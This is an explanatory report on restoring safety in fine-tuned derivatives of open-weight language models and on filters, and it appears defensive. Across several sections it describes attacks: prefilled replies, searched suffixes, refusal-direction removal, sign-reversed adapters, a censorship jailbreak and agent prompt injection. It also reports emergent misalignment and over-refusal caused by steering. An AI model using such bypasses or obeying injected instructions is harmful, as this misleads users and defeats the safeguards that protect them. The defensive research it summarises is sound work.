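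Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, retrained three instruct models that they had weakened by tuning on Dolly. The tuning had raised harmful compliance on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, to between 21% and 26%. Retraining cut it to 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3% for Llama-2-7B, close to the rates before tuning.

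Their method targets the weakness described earlier, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. It takes a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then compares the scores that the pre-trained and safety-trained models give to each possible next token. A higher score from the pre-trained model suggests that safety training had too little effect at that point. The method penalises the 100 tokens with the largest gaps. It also trains the model to imitate a "teacher" whose scores exaggerate the difference between the two models:

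teacher's score = 1.2 × safety-trained score − 0.2 × pre-trained score

If the safety-trained model gives a token a score of 5 and the pre-trained model gives it 10, the teacher's score is 4, so the token becomes less likely than it was in either model.

The repaired Llama-3.1-8B solved 78.1% of school maths problems, up from 72.4% after tuning and 75.2% before it. But the retraining data included the training questions from the same maths benchmark, so the score is weak evidence about whether the repair preserves other skills. The results also don't cover over-refusal.

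The team then supplied the start of a harmful reply and let the model continue. This attack succeeded 44.5% of the time against the repaired model and 47.4% against the original, compared with 69% to 73% for three methods that try to protect safety during tuning. Retraining therefore restored roughly the original model's resistance to this attack, which was weak. An integrator that hosts the model can block the attack more simply by not letting users write the beginning of the model's reply.

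### Patching with a single example

Jiawen Zhang and colleagues proposed a much shorter repair, which tunes the derivative on one safety example. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair on twelve derivatives each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Average harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 23.3% to 0.4% for the Llama derivatives and from 18.6% to 0.8% for the Qwen ones. The repair also reduced average task accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen.

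After patching, six of the Llama derivatives stayed within 2.5 percentage points of their previous accuracy, but the one tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the patched model probably often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it had started refusing the questions.

Aliev and colleagues compared this patch with their own method and may not have found its best settings. It's still reasonable for an integrator to try it, because a failure of this size would show up immediately in an ordinary test of the product's task.

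### Adding a safety vector

Another repair treats safety as something that an integrator can copy from one model and add to another. Someone takes the instruct model and tunes a copy of it on harmful examples until the copy stops refusing. Subtracting the copy's weights from the instruct model's leaves a "safety vector", with one number for every weight, that roughly captures what the harmful tuning destroyed. RESTA, a method that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria published in 2024, adds a portion of this vector to the derivative:

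repaired weights = derivative's weights + γ × (instruct weights − unsafe copy's weights)

The number γ sets the strength of the repair. Because the vector comes from the instruct model, integrators can use the same vector for all of that model's derivatives.

RESTA can also make a model less safe. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to three derivatives of Llama-3-8B. It cut unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% for a programming model and from 47.1% to 4.2% for a maths model, but raised them from 8.3% to 23.3% for a medical model. A firm that applied the vector without testing the result could have nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers from a fairly safe medical assistant.

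Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to interference between the safety vector and the changes the derivative needs for its task. Their method, EnchTable, computes the vector using a linear approximation of the model, which should keep unrelated changes out of it. It then shrinks the vector to a tenth of the length of the change made by task tuning, so a lightly tuned derivative gets a small correction. It also multiplies each layer's part of the vector by e⁻ˢ, where s measures how much the main directions of the safety vector and the task change overlap in that layer. A layer with no overlap gets the full correction, and a layer with s = 1 gets 37% of it.

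EnchTable worked best when the team changed only the feed-forward parts of the model, which process each token separately. Unsafe answers then fell to 1.9% for the programming model, 0.6% for the maths model and 0.2% for the medical model. The medical model answered 73.8% of exam questions correctly, compared with 73.7% before the repair. The method needs the pre-trained model and an instruct model of the same design to calculate how much tuning changed the derivative model.

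### Refusal directions and steering

Adding a safety vector changes many of a model's weights at once. With other repairs, integrators try to find the internal signal that leads to refusal and strengthen only that.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at the same layer and position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. If the layer produced only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0). Scaled to length one, it is v = (1, 0). Only the first number distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in this example.

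Every layer and token position gives a different candidate direction, so Chhabra and colleagues choose among them by experiment. They look for one that stops the model refusing harmful requests when they remove it and makes the model refuse harmless requests when they add it. They need only 160 prompts of each type. Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2024 and used it to attack models. Han and Takahashi report that removing the direction from the weights of Qwen chat models raised compliance with harmful requests to as much as 80%.

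Steering uses the direction as a defense, adding it to the activations while the model answers. SafetyLock, one such method, computes its directions once from the original model and reuses them for each derivative. In its original paper, SafetyLock cut harmful answers from about 60% to below 1% in models tuned on toxic data. When Han and Takahashi tried it on the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives from their audit, resistance to harmful requests rose by only 5.8 points, and the score for accepting harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 16.2.

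This probably happens because SafetyLock shifts the activations by a fixed amount, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Chhabra and colleagues found the same fault in an extreme form when they tested a basic steering method called Activation Addition, which increased refusals of everyday instructions by 89 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model. Even CAST, which steers only under conditions that the operator sets, increased them by 56 to 66 points, which would still make a product unfit to ship.

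HyperSafe also works while the model is running, but it reads the activations without changing them. The integrator runs 50 prompts from the product's field through the derivative and averages the activations at each layer. A separate network, trained beforehand on other derivatives of the same model, turns these averages into the weights of a classifier 3% to 4% of the size of the main model. The classifier reads the activations for every user prompt and estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the derivative answers as usual.

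Aliev and colleagues tested this on derivatives that the network had not seen in training. Before the repair, average compliance with three lists of harmful requests was between 19% and 31%. Afterward, no derivative exceeded 0.7%. Average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. The largest drops, about 3.5 points each, were in Llama derivatives tuned on news classification and on Dolly.

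HyperSafe is a filter that uses the model's activations. It doesn't restore the derivative's own refusals, so removing the classifier brings back the unsafe model. Ordinary task questions are also a weak test of over-refusal because few of them sound dangerous. Before HyperSafe can be used, someone must tune many derivatives of the same model and train a classifier for each, which the team did for 18 datasets in each experiment. That work suits a developer or a host more than a single integrator.

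### Editing the weights once

An integrator can get an effect like steering without altering activations during each answer. Han and Takahashi do this with the Safety Direction Adapter, a small file of weight changes that strengthens the refusal signal.

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. The amount of Wx that lies along the refusal direction v is a single number, vᵀWx. The adapter adds a fraction λ of that amount back along v:

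new output = Wx + λv(vᵀWx) = (W + λv(vᵀW))x

The change to the weights is therefore

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Suppose v = (1, 0), λ = 0.2 and Wx = (3, 4). The amount along v is 3, so the adapter adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the first number and nothing to the second. The output becomes (3.6, 4). The size of the correction depends on how much refusal signal the layer already produces, so an output of (0, 4) would not change.

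ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it fits the smallest possible form of the LoRA format described earlier. An integrator can attach the adapter to a derivative, test the result and remove it. The same adapter, made from the instruct model, is used for all of that model's derivatives, so the W used to compute it must be the instruct model's. The calculation above is therefore exact for the instruct model and approximate for a derivative. The main version of the adapter uses a separate direction for each layer.

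Tuning lowered the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives' score for resisting harmful requests by an average of 4.9 points. The adapter raised it by 8.5 points to 59.3, above the instruct model's 55.8. Averaged over all four of the audit's measures, the instruct model scored 40.2, the derivatives 36.1 and the repaired derivatives 38.4, so the adapter recovered about 55% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss was in general ability, which the adapter did not restore at all.

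The table shows how scores changed after each repair, in points out of 100. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Repair and group of derivatives | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyLock, Llama-3.2-1B | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA, Llama-3.2-1B | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
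| Adapter, Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Adapter, Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Adapter, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Adapter, Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

RESTA and the adapter tie on the average for the small Llama models, but an integrator might prefer RESTA for a product whose users often ask harmless questions that sound alarming. For the larger models, the adapter recovered only about a tenth of the average loss at 8B, and at 27B it left the models slightly worse overall because they refused more harmless requests.

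The main fault of the small Qwen derivatives was that they already refused too many harmless requests. Strengthening refusal could hardly fix that, and the adapter lowered their score for accepting such requests from 26.3 to 24.4. A cruder version, which applied a single direction at full strength in every layer, raised these models' resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but cut their score for accepting harmless requests to 4.6.

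Some of the over-refusal comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi had calculated the harmless average partly from test questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The resulting adapter lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.8 points for Vikhr-Instruct and 4.2 points for a Qwen derivative tuned on harmful examples. When they used everyday instructions from Alpaca instead, the adapter raised acceptance by 1.2 and 4.5 points, respectively, but the Qwen model's gain in resisting harmful requests shrank from 4.6 to 1.6 points. These are only two models, but the experiment is easy to repeat, and an integrator could also try ordinary requests from its own product.

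The team also could not tell in advance which derivatives the adapter would help. Among the Llama derivatives, the similarity between a model's refusal direction and the instruct model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but it predicted both the damage and the benefit of repair poorly. Aegis-SFT-DPO had a low similarity and gained 6.5 points on the four-measure average, while Sushi-Coder, whose direction had hardly changed, gained 0.1. Three of the eight Llama derivatives had lower averages after the repair. An integrator therefore has to test the repaired model.

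### Limiting the edit to inputs that resemble harmful ones

The Safety Direction Adapter strengthens the refusal signal for every input that contains some of it, including harmless ones. Chhabra and colleagues designed SPECTRA to restrict the change. They run harmful prompts through the derivative, record the outputs of a layer, and use a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions that account for most of those outputs. A matrix Π then keeps the part of any output that lies along these directions and discards the rest. If h is the layer's normal output and r is the refusal direction, the new output is

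h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

where α sets the strength. Without Π, this would be the same calculation as the adapter's.

For example, let r = (1, 0) and α = 0.2, and suppose that outputs for harmful prompts lie mostly along the diagonal, where both numbers are equal. Π then replaces each number with the average of the two. An output of (3, 4) becomes (3.5, 3.5) under Π, so SPECTRA adds 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 to the first number, giving (3.7, 4). An output of (3, −3) becomes (0, 0), so SPECTRA leaves it unchanged, whereas the adapter would have changed it to (3.6, −3).

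In practice the restriction is looser than this. Π keeps 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions for the medical and financial Llama derivatives, and 3,096 for the legal one. Many harmless inputs must have much of their activity inside such a large space. But the team found that the refusal signal passing through Π was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. At an earlier token, it was about equally strong for both.

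The researchers tested SPECTRA on three derivatives of Llama-2-7B-chat and two of Gemma-2-9B. The table gives harmful compliance before and after the repair. The "searched suffix" attack, known as GCG, uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that defeats refusal when added to a request. The "rewritten prompt" attack, known as TAP, uses another language model to revise the request repeatedly.

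| Derivative | Harmful requests from its own field | Searched suffix | Rewritten prompt | Change in refusals of everyday instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | +0.2 points |
| Llama, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | −0.8 points |
| Llama, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
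| Gemma, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | +1.3 points |

The requests from each model's own field are the best evidence because they were not used to calculate the refusal direction. SPECTRA substantially improved four of the five derivatives on these requests. The apparent gain for the financial Llama model is about two of the 142 test prompts. The attack results are less independent, since AdvBench supplied prompts for both the refusal direction and the general safety tests. The suffixes found by search still worked nearly half the time on two of the Llama models.

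Before the repair, none of the Llama derivatives complied with any of the plain AdvBench requests. They still refused obviously harmful requests but had lost some of their refusals for requests in their own field. A firm that tested only with a general list would miss that loss.

SPECTRA raised refusals of everyday instructions by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for ROSI, an earlier method that also adds a refusal direction to the weights. This difference supports the idea that restricting the edit helps. But everyday instructions are an easier test than the audit by Han and Takahashi, in which many of the harmless prompts sounded dangerous. SPECTRA also mostly preserved task performance. The largest drop was five points on a yes/no reading test, for the financial Gemma model.

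Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength and the number of dimensions separately for each model, so a firm's first attempt may produce somewhat worse results. Using a single refusal direction and setting for a whole family of models, as in the adapter, would be easier but might fit each derivative less well.

### Repair during compression

An integrator that compresses a derivative model to serve it more cheaply already has to adjust the model's weights, and can use that step to restore refusals. *Q-realign* does this by changing how the compression software chooses its settings.

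The method first trains a simple classifier on each layer of the original instruct model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It then compresses the derivative model one layer at a time. At each layer, it searches for settings that keep the output for harmless prompts close to the uncompressed output, while moving the activations for harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would have refused. The integrator needs harmful prompts for this but doesn't have to write refusals to them.

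With 8-bit compression, the average harmful-compliance rate of tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy dropped from 47.9% to 47.2%. That average mostly reflects deliberate poisoning, since four of the five copies were tuned on data containing malicious examples. The copy tuned only on harmless data had a rate of just 3.1% before the repair and 0.8% after. When 10% of the tuning data was malicious, the method cut harmful compliance from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

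These are large gains for a step that many firms perform anyway. The main results don't include over-refusal, though, and the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The method also doesn't help a firm that downloads an already compressed file, unless the firm can get the uncompressed derivative.

### How much the test scores prove

The Safety Direction Adapter has the most complete set of measurements, including over-refusal and general ability, but its tests are fairly easy. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark to find the refusal direction and the other 40% to score the repair. The scored prompts were unseen, but they came from the same collections and probably resembled the others in style and subject. They didn't test the repaired models against attacks that adapt to the repair, and they explicitly claim no robustness to such attacks. An integrator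 can therefore learn something from the scores about how the repaired models handle ordinary users, but very little about how they handle persistent ones.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. For the small models, using only one of the audit's three AI judges instead of their majority vote could turn the average safety gain into a loss. Some verdicts changed for reasons that were hard to see in the text. In one case, a Qwen derivative began its answer by saying that malware authors could do what the user had asked about. The repaired model's answer began the same way, but the judges now counted it as a refusal.

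Most of these methods also depend on a well-aligned model from the same family, and the derivative's own refusal direction isn't a good substitute. In a preliminary test on the medical Llama derivative, without Π, Chhabra and colleagues cut the success rate of searched suffixes from 31% to 4% by adding the original model's refusal direction to one layer. Adding the derivative's own direction to the same layer cut it only to 25%. A firm would have to retrain or rely on filters if it doesn't know which model its derivative came from, or if that model never had good safety training.

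The same tools can remove refusals. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the sign of a published adapter and use it to weaken a model, and they recommend controlling who gets such files. An integrator that keeps the repaired model on its own servers does not add to this risk.

### Tuning a repaired model again

An integrator may want to tune a repaired model on new data a few months later. The results above come from tests run straight after the repair, so they don't show what a second round of tuning would do.

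The closest evidence comes from Bach and colleagues, who also applied their retraining method to instruct models before any tuning had weakened them. They then tuned both the retrained and the original versions on Dolly with the same settings and measured harmful compliance on AdvBench.

| Model | Ordinary version after tuning | Strengthened version after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.4% | 4.4% |
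| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The extra training roughly halved harmful compliance in three models and reduced it further in the fourth, but every strengthened model still complied with some harmful requests after a single pass of training on harmless data. A model that had lost and regained its refusals might hold up better or worse than these did, but it would be unwise to assume that a repair is permanent.

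In a related test of HyperSafe, Aliev and colleagues generated classifiers for four Llama derivatives tuned with LoRA, then attached them unchanged to versions in which tuning had adjusted all the weights. Average harmful compliance in those versions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The classifiers evidently still work after some change in the model's weights, but both versions of each model had learned the same tasks, and a new task might alter the activations more.

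Repairs that need no training have a practical advantage because the integrator can repeat them after each round of tuning. The integrator can detach the Safety Direction Adapter, tune the derivative, reattach the adapter and rerun its tests. With SPECTRA, it would keep an unedited copy of the derivative, tune that copy, and recalculate Π from the new version's activations. The refusal direction comes from the original instruct model, so further tuning of the derivative doesn't change it.

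## Which other behaviours can an integrator retrain?

An integrator may want to change more than a model's refusals. Some models repeat a government's positions on political questions, some give malicious answers after tuning on flawed data, and some obey prompt injections. Companies and researchers have retrained models to correct each of these faults. Each time, early test results looked excellent, but later tests revealed failures that the early ones had missed.

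### Political censorship and slant

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It refused questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or gave the official line, even when people ran it on their own machines. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as harmful. Only 2.7% of the censored answers were open refusals, so a firm that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the problem. In the rest, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory.

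Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 called R1 1776 the next month. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China and a classifier found 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers that imitated its usual reasoning. In Perplexity's own test of 1,000 prompts, the original censored its answers to about 85% and R1 1776 censored none. Scores on four public benchmarks hardly changed, with the largest drop on competition maths, from 80.96% to 79.8%.

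Microsoft used more than ten times as many examples for its own version, *MAI-DS-R1*, also released in 2025. Its Hugging Face page lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from a public collection. The safety examples were a sensible precaution because tuning can easily weaken refusals. Microsoft tested the model on 320 harmful requests and reports that it produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. In a separate test of 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%, the same as R1 1776, and its answers were more relevant. R1 1776 had also become significantly worse at school maths in Chinese.

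Few integrators could repeat this work on the full R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters. Naseh and colleagues say that retraining a model that large is beyond academic resources.

Their independent check of R1 1776 confirmed Perplexity's main result, finding no censored answers to any of the 10,030 questions. They also compared its accuracy with that of the original R1 on a sample of 600 questions, using a jailbreak to make the original answer. One AI judge found the original more accurate 58% of the time, and another found it more accurate 62.5% of the time. These comparisons between pairs of answers don't show how often either model was wrong. In one case, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and had co-written Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. An AI judge marked both claims as false. The retraining may have taught the model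 to produce a dissident's biography whether or not it knew the facts.

The jailbreak adds a short text that makes R1 start reasoning. With this text, 97.86% of the prompts got past the censorship. A firm that runs R1 on its own servers could add such a text to its prompt template without retraining the model.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for censored topics a fixed list of questions might miss. The program starts the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics" and lets the model continue. It then checks which of the listed topics the model refuses to discuss, and uses those to search for more. On a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, the program found no political censorship at full precision, but a compressed 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics. Perplexity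 had tested the full-precision model but served the compressed one to customers, a mistake it fixed in April 2025.

That mistake may partly explain the results of an earlier test by the China Media Project (2025). Its researchers found R1 1776 more nuanced in English but largely unchanged in Chinese. When asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the model praised the Chinese government's work there. The researchers used Perplexity's free service in or before early March, so they may have been testing the compressed model.

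Slant also survives in other derivatives. In *Guided Intelligence*, written for the same organisation, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built outside China on Chinese models. They found none entirely free of official Chinese messaging. The Japanese company Abeja had built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japanese control. When the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model answered that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. The study was qualitative and asked each question only three times, so it doesn't show how common such answers are. Its results do suggest that internet access can reduce slant without changing the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Chinese government's position when it ran offline, but gave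 balanced answers to some of the same questions when it could look up outside sources.

Another approach, called distillation, is to train a different model on the Chinese model's answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The new model didn't inherit the censorship. This is encouraging, but it covers one pair of models, and CTGT did not test general safety.

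A firm also needs a neutral standard to train towards, which is hard to find. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* describes research by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, who found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also more positive about the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese. An integrator that uses such a model to write or grade its Chinese examples could import some of the slant it is trying to remove.

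*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a "partly editable component" of what the model learned, which seems about right. Open refusals are fairly easy to remove, but slanted or invented answers are harder to find and fix. Integrators also have to repeat the work for each new model. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no provider on that marketplace has served Microsoft's version of R1 since December 2025, and DeepSeek has since moved on to V4.

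### Broad misalignment after narrow tuning

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike the loss of refusals, it involves harmful answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong sign of it on a standard jailbreak benchmark, so an integrator that tested only for refusals would probably miss it.

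In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder for a firm to spot in its data. Misalignment appeared once wrong answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the coding data. The risk from ordinary data may be lower, because a model wrote the bad advice. When the team tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

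To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features. One feature responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and it was more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the tuned models reduced them. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, along with their other habits.

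If so, a repair only has to bring back the model's usual character, and a small amount of data might be enough. The team tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. These results came from the same 44 questions that the team had used to detect the fault, so they also tried a broader set. On that set, every kind of bad behaviour became rarer, but some had not returned to the original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. An integrator should therefore take its good examples from the same field as the bad ones.

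GPT-4o is a closed model, but Rao and colleagues tried the repair on an open-weight one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples realigned it, and the second round of risky advice seemed to do no harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the model became misaligned again in the last round. They write in the abstract that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared after this correction, though in the results section they still describe realignment soon after the switch to safe data. Either way, the repair did not protect the model from later training on risky advice, and an integrator should match the length and style of good and bad examples before trusting such a result.

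More seriously, a repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could look aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

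Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start had the same weakness. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when 20% of the training data was insecure code.

| Model | Standard questions | Same questions, answer formatted as code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

The team also found this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For an integrator, the cue may be the task the product is normally used for. A firm that tuned a coding assistant on bad code, repaired it with polite conversation and tested it only with general questions would miss any misbehaviour that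 appears only when customers use it to code. The repair may still be worthwhile, since Dubiński and colleagues' interventions often reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present.

Steering the model's activations instead of retraining it seems to work less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. Two methods of steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

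Emergent misalignment may be easier to prevent than to repair. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, with larger models more susceptible. Stopping training earlier often avoided it, and with medical data prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment in every model and field tested, at rates between 16.67% and 35%. The training data may explain much of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues had already found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code. A firm can't rely on its choice of model for protection, but saving several checkpoints and testing each takes little extra work.

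Penalties during training are less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two that failed because the model developed other internal routes to the same behaviour. One of them stopped working by the second pass through the data.

### Obeying instructions hidden in data

A model receives its user's request and a web page as one stream of text, and it has no built-in way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this weakness in AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. It gave the agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were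 on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The American models included closed ones, so part of the gap may come from protections outside the weights.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried to repair this fault by training in *Meta SecAlign* (2025). They gave Llama models a new slot in the prompt template for untrusted data, separate from the user's instructions. They then took ordinary instruction examples and planted an extra command in the data. For each example, the model learned from two answers: a wanted one that follows the user, and an unwanted one that follows the planted command. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

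loss = −log σ(β[log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_u / q_u)])

where p is the tuned model's probability of an answer, q is the original model's, and the subscripts w and u mark the wanted and unwanted answers. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts. Before training, p equals q and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the wanted answer and cuts that of the unwanted one to a tenth, the bracket becomes log 20, or about 3. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.55.

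The result is a LoRA adapter, and the team published the full training recipe. Although the training data was generic instructions, the largest model, based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also resisted prompt injections when it called tools and browsed the web. It was about as useful as commercial models with similar training. The integrator must put every web page and tool result in the data slot, because the model is trained to follow instructions in the user slot.

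Later testing produced much worse results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including Meta SecAlign. They adapted each attack to the defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for many of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Training of this kind can stop crude injections, but a firm still has to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

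### Examples and cheap checks

These cases suggest that a behaviour may be easier to repair when an integrator can show the wanted behaviour in examples and check it easily. Open censorship fits this pattern because Perplexity could write the answers it wanted and anyone can count refusals. Slant also fits, because it has been harder to remove and judging it takes someone who knows the subject in each language.

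Prompt injection is the clearest example of a behaviour that is hard to train away even though generating examples and checking results are both easy to automate. One program can make thousands of examples by pasting commands into documents, and another can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email, but training still fails against people who study the defence and design new attacks. Emergent misalignment is also difficult because the usual check is easy to run but misses some failures. A model can pass a few dozen general questions and still misbehave when a prompt looks like its old training data.

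The amount of data needed is also hard to predict. OpenAI's team used about 120 examples, Perplexity 40,000 and Microsoft about 460,000. Part of the difference is that censorship covers hundreds of topics in many languages. But R1 already contained much of the censored information. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on Azure, R1 itself generated the answers used to retrain it. A firm that cares about twenty topics in one language might therefore need far fewer examples, but it would have to test this.

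How closely future prompts resemble the repair examples, and whether an opponent can choose those prompts, may be a better guide to what an integrator can retrain than either part of the hypothesis. An integrator can make the examples more like future prompts by taking them from its own product, in its own languages and formats, but it can't control what a stranger writes on a web page that its agent will read.

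## How much protection can input and output filters put back?

Filters don't change the weights, so an integrator can add one to any model, including a derivative whose refusals it couldn't restore. Good filters catch most plainly worded harmful requests, but they miss many that differ from their training examples. They also flag some harmless requests. Because nearly all requests to a typical product are harmless, these false alarms can outnumber correct flags by more than twenty to one.

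### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models are small language models, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is typical. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it receives the conversation, a list of prohibited categories such as violence, self-harm and personal data, and instructions for formatting its reply. It then labels the user's latest message or the assistant's latest answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, and gives the category. For an answer, it also reports whether the assistant refused.

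Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is for text that some products would allow and others wouldn't. To find examples, Alibaba's team trained guard models on different mixes of safe and unsafe text and applied the label where the models' classifications conflicted. An integrator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which allows it.

Other guards return numbers. Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags a message if any score reaches 0.5 (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*). An integrator can move this threshold or set a different one for each category. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms.

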